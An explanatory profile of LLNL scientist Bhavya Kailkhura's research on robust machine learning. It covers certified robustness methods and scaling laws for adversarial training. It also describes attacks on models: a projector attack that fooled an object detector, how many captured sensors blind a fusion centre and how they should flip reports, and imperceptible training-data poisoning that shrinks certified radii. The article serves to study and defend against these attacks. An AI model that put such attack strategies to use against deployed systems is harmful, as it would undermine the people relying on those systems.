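# Bhavya Kailkhura's work on robust and trustworthy AI at Lawrence Livermore

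## Who is Bhavya Kailkhura, and what does he say about AI risk?

Bhavya Kailkhura is a computer scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US nuclear weapons and science laboratory in California. He works on the reliability of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program (the "model") learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Most of the models in his research are neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple arithmetic units. He has developed ways to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's answer, studied how compression affects reliability, and tested language models such as ChatGPT for safety, fairness and privacy. Nearly all of this is joint work with colleagues at the laboratory and at universities, and other researchers led much of it.

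### Career

Kailkhura grew up in a remote Himalayan region of India and finished a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at 19, according to an undated LLNL profile, *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*. He then moved to Syracuse University, where he earned a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering in 2016 and won the All University Doctoral Prize for his thesis, *Distributed Inference and Learning with Adversarial Data*, according to his LLNL staff page, *Bhavya Kailkhura*.

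He came to Livermore as an intern in 2015, returned as a postdoctoral researcher in 2016 and became a staff scientist in 2018. He belongs to the laboratory's Center for Applied Scientific Computing, sits on the council of its Data Science Institute and leads the institute's work on "Safe and Responsible AI". Much of that work serves other departments, and his team evaluates and stress-tests models together with specialists in materials science, energetics and biology.

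### How a model can fail

Models in use often encounter conditions that were missing from their training data, which researchers call distribution shift. The shift can be accidental, as when a model trained on clear photographs is given blurred ones, or someone can cause it deliberately. Kailkhura groups the two together in *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a summary of a research project he led at Livermore, because in both cases models behave "in a highly unpredictable manner".

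An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The altered input usually looks normal to a person. In *Robust and Efficient Machine Learning for Mission-Critical Applications*, the slides of a talk from 2022 or later, Kailkhura described an attack that his laboratory's team carried out on a physical object. The team used a light projector to shine patterns onto a scene in front of a camera, and a widely used object detector then failed to see a coffee cup or mistook it for a pair of scissors. The attackers needed no access to the detector's inner workings.

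In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, corrupting the training data so that the model misbehaves once deployed, even if its inputs are ordinary.

Developers usually check whether a model withstands such things by training it on one set of data and testing it on another. In his slides, Kailkhura rejects this as a security test because an attacker can send inputs unlike anything in the test set. Developers can also attack their own model. Its empirical robustness is the share of inputs it still gets right under the attacks they tried, and that figure holds only until somebody finds a better attack. Kailkhura notes that attackers broke almost all such rule-of-thumb defences soon after their inventors proposed them.

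Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the model's output. The slides report certified accuracy of about 32% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and between 13% and 16% on the larger ImageNet set. For those shares of the test images, no attacker who stays within the limit can succeed, however much computing power they have. The remaining images have no guarantee, although many of them may in practice withstand every known attack.

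### The doctoral problem: sensors that send false reports

Before neural networks, Kailkhura worked on a simpler system with the same weakness. Many cheap sensors watch for a signal, such as a radio transmission or an intruder. To save power and bandwidth, each sends a single bit to a fusion centre, 1 for "signal" or 0 for "no signal". The centre combines the bits to decide whether the signal is there. An attacker can capture some of the sensors and reprogram them to send false bits. Engineers call these sensors Byzantines, after a classic puzzle about an army in which some of the generals are traitors.

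In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) asked how many sensors must be Byzantines, meaning captured by an attacker, before the sensors' reports become useless to the centre that receives them. They assumed that captured sensors measure as well as honest ones and have no extra knowledge of the truth. They also assumed that the centre knows what share of the sensors the attacker controls, but not which ones.

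Suppose an honest sensor reports a signal 80% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there is none. A Byzantine sensor that always flips its report will report a signal 20% of the time when there is one and 90% of the time when there is none. If half the sensors are Byzantine, each report the centre receives has a 50% chance of indicating a signal, whether there is one (half of 80 plus half of 20) or not (half of 10 plus half of 90). The centre is then "blind", in the paper's term, and can only guess from how common such signals are in general.

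With other shares of Byzantines, all of them flipping every bit, the same sensors give these figures:

| Share of Byzantines | Reports of "signal" when there is one | Reports of "signal" when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 10% |
| 25% | 65% | 30% |
| 40% | 56% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 44% | 58% |

The general rule takes one line. Let *d* be the chance that a sensor detects a signal that is there, *f* the chance of a false alarm, and *α* the share of Byzantines. Let *p* be the chance that a Byzantine turns a 0 into a 1, and *q* the chance that it turns a 1 into a 0. The gap between the two right-hand columns is then

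(*d* − *f*) × (1 − *α*(*p* + *q*)).

The gap closes when *α* = 1/(*p* + *q*). Since neither *p* nor *q* can exceed 1, the smallest share of captured sensors that closes it is one half, however accurate the sensors are. The formula also shows that flipping reports does more harm than sending uninformative ones. A captured sensor that always sends 1 (*p* = 1, *q* = 0) contributes no information but doesn't cancel other sensors' reports, so the attacker would have to capture every sensor to blind the centre that way.

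An attacker who controls more than half the sensors can flip too many bits. In the last row of the table, the reports are inverted but informative again, and a centre that knew the attacker's strategy could reverse them. An attacker with 60% of the sensors should flip five of every six bits to keep the reports uninformative.

Below one half, the centre always retains some information, and the attacker tries to leave it as little as possible. Kailkhura and his co-authors had already shown that flipping every bit is the best attack on very large networks. The 2013 paper showed that it is not always the best attack in networks of limited size, when the attacker does not know how the centre combines the bits and tries only to make each report as misleading as possible. With the sensors in the example, if the signal is present on fewer than one occasion in nine, the attacker does best to change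 0s into 1s but never 1s into 0s. Most 1s are then false alarms, so changing them into 0s would correct more errors than it caused. If the centre knows the attacker's strategy and uses the best possible rule against it, flipping every bit is again the most damaging attack.

The threshold of one half depends on every sensor connecting directly to the centre. In many real networks, distant sensors are out of range and relay their bits through nearer ones, forming a tree. A Byzantine in such a tree can falsify its own bit and every bit it relays. In *Distributed Detection in Tree Topologies with Byzantines*, Kailkhura, Brahma and colleagues (2013) called the Byzantine and the sensors whose bits pass through it "covered", and proved that the bits reaching the centre become useless for detection when Byzantines cover half the network.

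An attacker can cover half the network by capturing very few sensors. Their example tree has fourteen sensors, with two next to the centre, four below them and eight at the bottom. Each of the top two covers seven sensors, counting itself, two in the middle row and four at the bottom. Capturing one of those two, 7% of the network, is therefore enough, while an attacker confined to the bottom row would need seven of its eight sensors. This assumes that the centre cannot reliably tell which sensor a bit came from. They defend the assumption by arguing that low-power networks often leave out such labels and that a captured sensor could forge them anyway.

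The lesson for the designer is to build a wide, shallow tree. If ten sensors sit next to the centre, each with its own branch of equal size, capturing one of them affects a tenth of the network. Kailkhura and his co-authors treated the design as a game in which the builder chooses the tree first and the attacker, on a fixed budget, then picks the most damaging sensors to capture, with those near the centre costing more. Their algorithm finds the best tree within the builder's budget, which is the one with the fewest levels and, among those, the most branches. A follow-up, *Distributed Detection in Tree Networks* (Kailkhura and Brahma, 2014), added a defence based on reputation. Such schemes generally score each sensor by how well its record fits the centre's overall decisions or the behaviour expected of an honest sensor.

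These results are exact because the setting is so simple. Each sensor sends one bit, the measurements are independent, and the share of captured sensors is known. Neural networks are not as simple, but data poisoning raises the same question of how much corruption a system can absorb before its output becomes worthless. In that case, corrupted training examples take the place of the captured sensors.

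### His statements on AI risk

Kailkhura thinks the risks of AI grow with its abilities. In LLNL's undated profile of him, he argues that each gain in what AI can do makes it more pressing to look for new dangers to safety and security. He adds that "AI failures could behave in unfamiliar ways" and that without work on the problem now "we may be unprepared to manage their consequences". He gives no example of an unfamiliar failure, so he could mean anything from an odd error in a laboratory instrument to something much larger.

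The profile is more concrete about where the danger comes from. Adversaries may exploit an AI system through cyberattacks or data poisoning, and the system's own users may misunderstand how it works or where it is likely to fail. This view of risk is broader than that of the sensor papers, which considered only harm from attackers. A mathematical guarantee that a network withstands certain changes to its input does not help a user who trusts it with a task it was never fit for.

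His case for guarantees rests on what the laboratory calls "high regret" applications, in which a faulty decision can endanger people or cost a great deal. Kailkhura's project summary names automated threat recognition, asteroid detection and the security of critical infrastructure. In such work, a good average score is not enough if nobody can predict when the system will next fail. In the journal editorial *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Kailkhura, Chen and colleagues (2021) called the sensitivity of models to changed conditions "a major hurdle" to their acceptance in high-regret uses. They mentioned small changes in the orientation of an image, minute adversarial corruptions and bias in the data.

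In his talk, Kailkhura called existing AI techniques "quite brittle" and asked whether machine learning is useless for high-regret work. He answered that it need not be, because engineers can verify important properties of a network and train networks with verification in mind. He called the result "Foolproof AI" and gave the example of a guarantee that a self-driving car will always stop at a stop sign. The results in the slides are much weaker than the name and the example suggest, because the method certifies only about a third of the pictures in a standard test, and only against changes that somebody has described mathematically. He does state the second restriction in the slides, where the guarantees against deliberate changes extend to any shift "that can be modelled".

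When he discusses language models, his emphasis shifts from proof to measurement. "You can't look at one single aspect of trustworthiness," he told LLNL for an article on two papers that a leading machine learning conference accepted in 2024, including the TrustLLM study of 16 language models. A model that scores well on ethics may still be easy to attack. His most recent dated remark among the laboratory's articles concerns fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose. LLNL (2025) quoted him in its March newsletter after a paper he had co-written on a popular low-cost form of fine-tuning won a workshop prize. He asked the field to "reflect deeply on the unintended consequences" of methods that may compromise a model's fairness. The worry in that case is that developers will fine-tune a model to remove toxic behaviour and believe it is safe when some of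 that behaviour remains.

Despite these concerns, Kailkhura sounded optimistic in the 2024 article. He said that any major technological breakthrough has good and bad effects, and that he was "pretty confident that we will improve powerful AI models" and solve key scientific problems with them. He closed with "We need to be proactive and move quickly." In context, this seems to be a call for faster research on making models safe and useful, rather than a view on how fast companies should build stronger ones. The only support he gave for his confidence was his years of work on the problem, and the models under study at the time were from the generation of ChatGPT, Vicuna and Llama 2.

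Nearly all of these remarks concern national security, as one would expect given his employer. He told the laboratory that in this setting AI technologies "come with the responsibility to be safe and secure". He comes closest to discussing government policy in a November 2023 newsletter, in which LLNL (2023) reported his election as a senior member of the engineers' association IEEE. There he described Livermore's research on dependable AI as "aligning with" President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the month before. The remark is a courtesy in an acceptance statement, and he did not say there which of the order's provisions he favoured, if any.

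Livermore has since published *AI in 8 Pages* (Giera, Gonzales and Donnison, 2025), a primer that advises lawmakers on AI. The Livermore Lab Foundation, which helped fund it, presents it as a guide for state legislators and stresses its call for technical experts and policymakers to work more closely together. Kailkhura is not one of its authors, so its recommendations are not evidence of his opinions.

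The quotations from interviews and announcements all come from the laboratory's own publicity, which was written to promote its research by people who had no reason to press him on hard questions. He or his co-authors wrote the editorial, the slides and the project summary, but these are for technical readers and cover only technical matters. He does not discuss in any of these sources whether people could lose control of advanced AI systems, what laws should govern the companies that build them, or whether anyone should pause their development, so his views on those questions are unknown.

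## Can a neural network's robustness be proved?

The guarantees in Kailkhura's slides came out of a Livermore project he led, number 20-ERD-014, with sixteen listed papers from 2020 to 2022. According to the project's summary, *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, its aims were certification, which means proving something about a finished network, and "assured design", which means training a network so that such a proof will succeed. The summary says the project opened the way to models that are "foolproof to intentional perturbations".

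No one can test every possible attack. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. If an attacker may move each one by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, each value has up to 17 options and the picture has up to 17^3,072 possible versions. Researchers therefore calculate a range that is certain to contain all the network's possible outputs, or they use sampling to estimate how far the input can move before the answer might change. Kailkhura has co-written papers on both approaches.

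### Enclosing the output between straight lines

Suppose a network contains the function *f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − 0.5*x* + 1, and an attacker can set *x* anywhere from −1 to 1. ReLU, a common unit in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, and −0.5*x* lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so *f* must lie between 0.5 and 2.5. These bounds are valid but loose, because *f* could reach 2.5 only if *x* were both 1 and −1 at once.

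Linear relaxation avoids this by keeping *x* in the calculation. If the input to a ReLU ranges from *l* (below 0) to *u* (above 0), its graph never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, *u*(*x* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). It never falls below a line *ax* through the origin, for any slope *a* between 0 and 1. In the example the upper line is 0.5*x* + 0.5, which gives

*f*(*x*) ≤ 0.5*x* + 0.5 − 0.5*x* + 1 = 1.5.

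A lower line with slope 0.5 gives

*f*(*x*) ≥ 0.5*x* − 0.5*x* + 1 = 1.

The function's true range is 1 to 1.5. A lower line with a slope of 0 or 1 would give a lower bound of only 0.5, no better than interval arithmetic.

A real network has thousands of such units in layers. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) work backwards from the output, replacing each unit with its lines, until they have enclosed the output between two linear functions of the input, whose worst cases are easy to compute. To certify a classification, they compute a lower bound on the correct answer's lead over each alternative. If every bound is above zero, no permitted change can alter the answer. If any bound is below zero, the network may be vulnerable, or the lines may be too loose to prove that it is robust.

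Earlier researchers had derived such bounds by hand for each new network design. The team's software library, auto_LiRPA, derives them automatically for almost any design. Kaidi Xu, Zhouxing Shi and Huan Zhang led the work equally, and Kailkhura was one of six other authors. The team also made certified training much faster by bounding the training loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network is, rather than the lead over every rival class, which multiplies the work by the number of classes. Certified training then took roughly three to five times as long as ordinary training.

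The best network on each set of images gave these results:

| Images | Largest change to each colour value | Right on unaltered images | Right under the attack tried | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 46.3% | 35.7% | 33.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 27.8% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Downscaled ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 1/255 | 16.2% | 10.3% | 8.7% |

The certified share is close to the share that survived the attack, so the bounds understate robustness only slightly. The loss in ordinary accuracy is larger. This network classifies fewer than half of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about nine in ten for networks trained without any defence. Adversarial training without a proof reduces accuracy less, though later Livermore work measured a ceiling for that method too. The 13% to 16% labelled "ImageNet" in Kailkhura's slides are the Tiny-ImageNet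 results, and the figure for all 1,000 ImageNet classes is about half as high.

The method also works on text, provided that someone lists the allowed word substitutions in advance. Xu and colleagues trained two small classifiers to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, and allowed an attacker to swap up to six words for listed synonyms. One was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word. After ordinary training, it judged 84.9% of unaltered sentences correctly, but the team could certify fewer than 1% against a single swap. After certified training, it judged 79.4% correctly, and the team could certify 76.6% against six swaps. The other was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. After certified training, it judged 78.5% correctly, and the team could certify 77.4% against six swaps. Kailkhura's slides understate these results by giving the certified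 accuracies as 23.4% and 22.6%, which are the shares that the method failed to certify.

Auto_LiRPA became the basis of α,β-CROWN. When a first attempt at a proof fails, this program searches for better lower slopes (the α in its name) and splits a ReLU's range at zero, since the ReLU is exactly a straight line on either side. According to Kailkhura's slides, α,β-CROWN won the 2022 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which compares such programs on speed and on the size of problem they can handle. It also did best on ACAS-Xu, a benchmark based on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

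### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of a network's inner workings, so it can handle much larger networks. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the majority answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard form of its guarantee in 2019. Let *σ* be the strength of the noise, *pA* the share of copies that receive the winning answer, and *pB* the share that receive the runner-up. No change smaller than

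*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

can alter the majority answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With *σ* = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. A vote of 99% to 1% raises it to 1.16, and a vote of 60% to 40% cuts it to 0.13.

The formula follows from the geometry of the noisy copies, which form a cloud around the input. If a flat boundary separated the two answers and 90% of the cloud lay on the correct side, the cloud's centre would be 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, or 0.64 when *σ* is 0.5. An attacker would have to push the centre that far to make the vote even. Cohen and his co-authors proved that no other shape of boundary lets the attacker succeed with a smaller push.

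The radius measures straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each colour value running from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker can change a single value in a CIFAR-10 image by 64% of its range, or all 3,072 values by just over 1% each. Stronger noise would enlarge the radius if the vote stayed the same, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise, so the winning margin shrinks.

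Smoothing has a theoretical limit when the attacker may change every value by the same small amount. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites proofs that, if the method uses only the vote shares, the largest change it can certify against shrinks as the input grows. For this kind of change, the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of values. A standard ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so its limit is one-seventh as large.

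Small changes to colour values also poorly describe how a camera's pictures vary. Turning a photograph of a car by 10 degrees alters nearly every value, usually by far more than smoothing can certify, although a person still sees the same car. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extended smoothing to such changes by randomly varying how much the picture is transformed. To certify against changes in brightness, for instance, the method classifies many copies of the picture at random brightness levels. The original argument still applies because brightening a picture twice is the same as brightening it once by the total. Blurring and sideways shifts also add up in this way.

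Turning a digital picture by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30 degrees once, because the computer has to estimate new colour values each time. The team therefore rotated each picture to many closely spaced angles (556 in a CIFAR-10 example) and used ordinary smoothing to certify a radius around each version. They then calculated the most the picture could change between neighbouring angles. If this change was smaller than the radius, the guarantee covered every angle in between.

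They tested 500 images from each set, and compared their networks with undefended ones under attacks that search for the most damaging setting:

| Images and change | Undefended network, right under attack | TSS network, right under attack | TSS network, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 21.4% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet, brightness and contrast up to 40% | 0.0% | 68.4% | 61.4% |
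| ImageNet, rotation up to 30° | 37.0% | 37.8% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, scaling up to 30% | 49.8% | 36.4% | 26.4% |

In the first two rows, TSS makes a badly vulnerable network fairly dependable. In the last row, however, the undefended network did better under attack than the certified one. Scaling has only one setting to vary, so the attack probably came close to the true worst case. Choosing the TSS network for that task would mean giving up about 13 points of accuracy to get the proof.

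All these certificates are statistical. Li and colleagues estimated the vote from up to 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. The bounds from auto_LiRPA do not have this risk.

### Adding more networks

Engineers often average the answers of several networks, called an ensemble, to improve accuracy. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, asked whether this also enlarges the guarantee. Averaging alone barely enlarges it. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 1.5, smoothing certified 21.9% of images for a single network and 24.2% for an average of three.

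Their explanation turns on gradients. A network's gradient at an image points in the direction in which a small change most quickly alters its confidence. If three networks have gradients that point the same way, one change to the image misleads all three. If the gradients point in different directions, a change that hurts one network does less harm to the others. Let *m* be the correct answer's average lead over a rival, *g* the length of the averaged gradient, and *β* a cap on how sharply the gradients can turn. The ensemble withstands every change smaller than *r* if, for every rival,

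*rg* + *βr*² ≤ *m*.

The left side is the most a change of size *r* can subtract from the lead. If two networks' gradients each have length 1, their average has length 1 when they point the same way and 0.71 when they are at right angles. Ignoring the *β* term, the second pair can withstand a change 1.4 times as large with the same lead. A bigger lead *m* also helps, because the attacker has more to overcome.

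Diversity-regularized training adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss to pursue both goals. For each pair of networks that classify a noisy image correctly, one penalty grows with the length of their summed gradients, and the other grows as their confidence in the right answer falls relative to the runner-up. On CIFAR-10, this raised the certified share at radius 1.5 from 24.2% to 30.3%. On ImageNet, the gains were smaller. At radius 2.5, the certified share rose from 26.2% to 29.0%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 55.2% to 49.8%.

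These certificates come from smoothing the finished ensemble, and the inequality only motivates the training. Yang and colleagues prove that smoothing keeps *β* below 2/*σ*². Since *m* cannot exceed 1, the inequality can then hold only for radii up to about 0.71*σ*. They set *σ* no higher than 1 on CIFAR-10, so at a radius of 1.5 the evidence that diverse gradients help is experimental.

Other researchers have questioned the explanation and the computing resources required. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2022) attributes the benefit of ensembles to averaging out the networks' individual errors, which makes the vote over noisy copies more decisive. Yang and colleagues call their training "lightweight", but *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) objects that it takes networks already trained for 150 rounds and trains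 them for another 150, with extra memory for the gradients.

### When the training data is corrupt

The certificates described so far apply to a network that has already been trained, but an attacker can weaken them by tampering with the training data. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) cut the average certified radius of a chosen class by more than 30% by altering training images imperceptibly and leaving their labels correct. The attack worked against three leading methods of training networks for smoothing, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Older poisoning attacks, designed to reduce accuracy, had mostly failed against the same methods.

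The remaining certificates are still true, because smoothing measures the poisoned network as it is, but they are smaller. An owner who has never seen the results from clean data has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides a guarantee against poisoning in offline reinforcement learning. In this setting, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from trajectories, which are recorded sequences of situations, actions and rewards. The guarantee covers an attacker who poisons the data by adding, removing or replacing up to a stated number of trajectories, whatever their content.

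COPA divides the trajectories into, say, 50 parts and trains a separate policy on each. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to a part based on its own content, so adding or removing a trajectory affects only one part and its policy. The 50 policies then vote on each action. The sensor networks in Kailkhura's doctoral work also combined votes, but there one captured sensor near the centre could corrupt many of the votes.

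Suppose the vote is 35 to 15. Each corrupted policy can switch one vote from the leading action to its rival, so nine of them reduce the vote to 26 to 24 and the leading action still wins. A tenth makes it 25 to 25, and the outcome depends on the rule for ties. The same action wins after any nine additions or removals of trajectories. The guarantee covers only four replacements, because each one can corrupt two policies by removing a trajectory from one part and adding another to a different part.

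A close vote has little or no protection. In tasks where the right action changes slowly, COPA can also count votes from the last few moments. In the paper's example, six policies split three to three, so one corrupted policy could change the action. Counting the last seven moments makes the vote 36 to 6, and two corrupted policies could not change that result. In experiments with 50 policies, counting recent votes helped in Freeway, a video game about crossing a road, but often did not help in the game Breakout or in a driving simulation, where good actions change more abruptly.

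COPA offers two guarantees. The first is that, in a given situation, the program will take the same action it would have taken without the poisoning. This is useful at critical moments, such as braking for a pedestrian, but it does not show that the action was a good one. It also does not cover what happens if the poisoning changes an earlier action and so leads the program into a different situation. The second guarantee is a minimum total reward for the whole run. COPA finds this minimum by searching through every action the attacker could cause and every situation that could result. The search works only if the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. Wu and colleagues suggest sampling the possible results when they are less predictable, which would make the guarantee statistical.

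### Does "foolproof" fit?

Each of these certificates covers one kind of change, up to one size. A network certified against shifts of 8/255 in each colour value has no guarantee against a tilted camera, and one certified against rotation has no guarantee against a sticker on the sign. TSS can cover some changes in combination. It certified 26.6% of ImageNet pictures against rotation up to 30 degrees, brightness shifts up to 20% and a very small change to the colour values, all at once. The light patterns that made a coffee cup invisible to a detector in Livermore's own demonstration probably changed many colour values by much more than 8/255, so a certificate for shifts of that size would probably not cover them.

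A certificate also shows only that an answer will not change, and that answer may be wrong. The percentages above count images that the network classified correctly, which the researchers could check because they had the labels. A car approaching a stop sign has no such label. To guarantee that the car "will always stop", as Kailkhura's slides put it, engineers would need a mathematical description of every way a stop sign can look, in any weather and from any angle, and a proof that covers them all.

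The claims in the papers are more careful than those in the project summary. Yang and colleagues write that they "cannot provide robustness guarantee for all possible real-world inputs", and Wu and colleagues warn users not to trust their guarantee blindly if an attacker can alter many trajectories. "Foolproof" is closest to accurate for small networks with a precise specification, such as those in the collision-avoidance benchmark. Their inputs are a few measurements, and engineers can state in advance which outputs would be dangerous.

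Large language models are a long way from having such proofs. The nearest result in this line of work is for the transformer that classifies sentences as positive or negative, with six words swapped for synonyms from a fixed list. Someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt, and the chatbot's output is open-ended text, for which "the same answer" has no agreed mathematical meaning. A certificate would first need a precise definition of an unacceptable reply, and then bounds that stay tight through a far larger network. In his slides, Kailkhura mentions large language models only as something to train and use more efficiently. DBLP lists many papers by him on language models from 2023 to March 2025, and none has certification in its title.

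## How reliable can training make a model, and can it tell when it is wrong?

The networks that best withstand known attacks have no certificate proving their robustness. Their developers train them on attacked images, which reduces accuracy much less than certified training does. On CIFAR-10, the certified network of Xu and colleagues misclassified more than half of the unaltered images. The best network trained on attacked images correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered images, and 73.71% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255.

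That network comes from a Livermore team of four that included Kailkhura. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked why such a simple problem, with ten kinds of object in tiny pictures, was still unsolved after a decade of research, and whether larger networks and more data would solve it.

### Training against an attacker

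Adversarial training sets two goals against each other:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of loss(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

Here *f* is the network, *θ* its weights, *x* a training image, *y* its correct label and *δ* the attacker's change, which can alter each colour value by at most 8/255. The attacker looks for the change that makes the network most wrong, and the developer adjusts the weights to keep the error small even under that change.

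Nobody can solve the attacker's half exactly for a large network, so the team approximated it in ten steps. Each step works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, moves the value by 2/255 in that direction, and limits its total change to 8/255. This search can miss the worst change, so the training reduces an underestimate of the worst loss and gives no guarantee. Certified training reduces an overestimate instead. With the extra steps, each round of training takes about nine times the usual computation.

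Researchers usually measure empirical robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that need no tuning. Each attack uses either the network's gradients or only its outputs. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

### A law with a floor

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, a common type of image network, with 6 to 316 million weights. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make up to 100 million synthetic ones for a single run. They also varied the quality of these images. Their measure was FID, a statistical distance from real images on which 0 is a perfect match, and their seven sets ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. From more than 200 training runs they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and its data:

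*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training images. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and the second is the loss from having too few images. *E* is the floor, the loss that remains however large *N* and *D* become. Image quality changes *B* to *B*(1 + FID)^ζ and *E* to *E*(1 + FID)^ε. The fitted values were *A* = 6.69, *B* = 9.89, *E* = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. Since ε is positive, poorer images raise the floor.

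For the largest of the eight networks, trained on 100 million of the best images, the three terms come to about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. Most of the loss is therefore the third term, the floor that adding weights or images does not lower. Halving the first term takes 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Doing both multiplies the computation by more than 350.

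To convert loss into accuracy, the team fitted the line accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496*L* to their runs, where *L* is the loss. With perfect synthetic images, the lowest achievable loss of 0.48 corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 90%. With the best images they had, the line gives about 84%. They estimated that getting close to 90%, which is also their estimate of human performance, would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect images. That would take 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 3,000 years, and is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their own best network.

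Within the range the team tested, the law made useful predictions. It implied that the earlier record holders were too large and had been trained on too few images. The team checked this by training a network of 79 million weights with the same amount of computation as an earlier leader of 267 million. The smaller network scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for the larger one. The team then trained a network of 366 million weights on 500 million images, some of them repeats, and it reached 73.71%, up from the previous record of 71.07%.

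The ceiling is less certain than these results because it assumes that the law holds across nearly nine more orders of magnitude of computation and that the line holds at losses well below any that a network reached. A second formula in the same paper, which treats poor images differently, puts the loss floor at 0.52, which would mean a ceiling of about 87% by the same line.

### When the attack changes the picture

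A ceiling below 100% might come from an error in the formula, or some of the test images might have no right answer. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of those images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later labelled the originals too. On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

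Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Some were unrecognisable, but in 39% of the invalid images the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, because the attack had added features of something else, such as a bird or a dog. The scoring would therefore reward a network for still answering "horse" when the altered picture shows a dog, even though that answer is worse.

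Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%, assuming they would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right.

The sample of raters is the obvious weakness. All three belonged to the research team, knew the dataset and knew that the pictures had been altered. The team concedes that three is few, but argues that raters need little training for ten distinct classes. It also put some of the images online as a public quiz and offered more on request, so outsiders can check that some attacked pictures no longer show the labelled object. That part of the finding seems secure, but the figure of 727 is much less certain.

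The close match between the two 90% figures is also weaker support than it looks. The raters mislabelled more than one in ten of the original images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The 2,629 images are those that fooled one network, and AutoAttack would produce different images against another network. That network's developers would have to repeat the exercise before comparing their score with 79.49%.

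### What more computing power buys

Kailkhura had already co-written a study with more pessimistic results. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the best accuracy under AutoAttack grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01. Ten times the computation would raise a score of 60% to about 61.4%, while the electricity bill would grow about ninefold. Their best network reached 60.14%. When they followed a published recipe that had scored 63.58%, they got only 59.92%, which they took as a sign that such methods depend on small details of the set-up.

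According to both studies, computing power alone will not solve the problem, but their estimates of how much improvement is still possible differ. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million synthetic images, compared with 300 million unique ones for the record network, so a shortage of data probably caused some of the slow growth they measured. Their formula also has no upper limit, so it cannot be used to predict where progress would stop.

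Bartoldson and colleagues look to more efficient training to reduce the compute needed. They cite *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2023), a survey by Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Davis Blalock of ways to speed up training by changing the procedure rather than the hardware. But even if a method cut training compute tenfold, human-level robustness would still take tens of millions of times as much compute as the record network.

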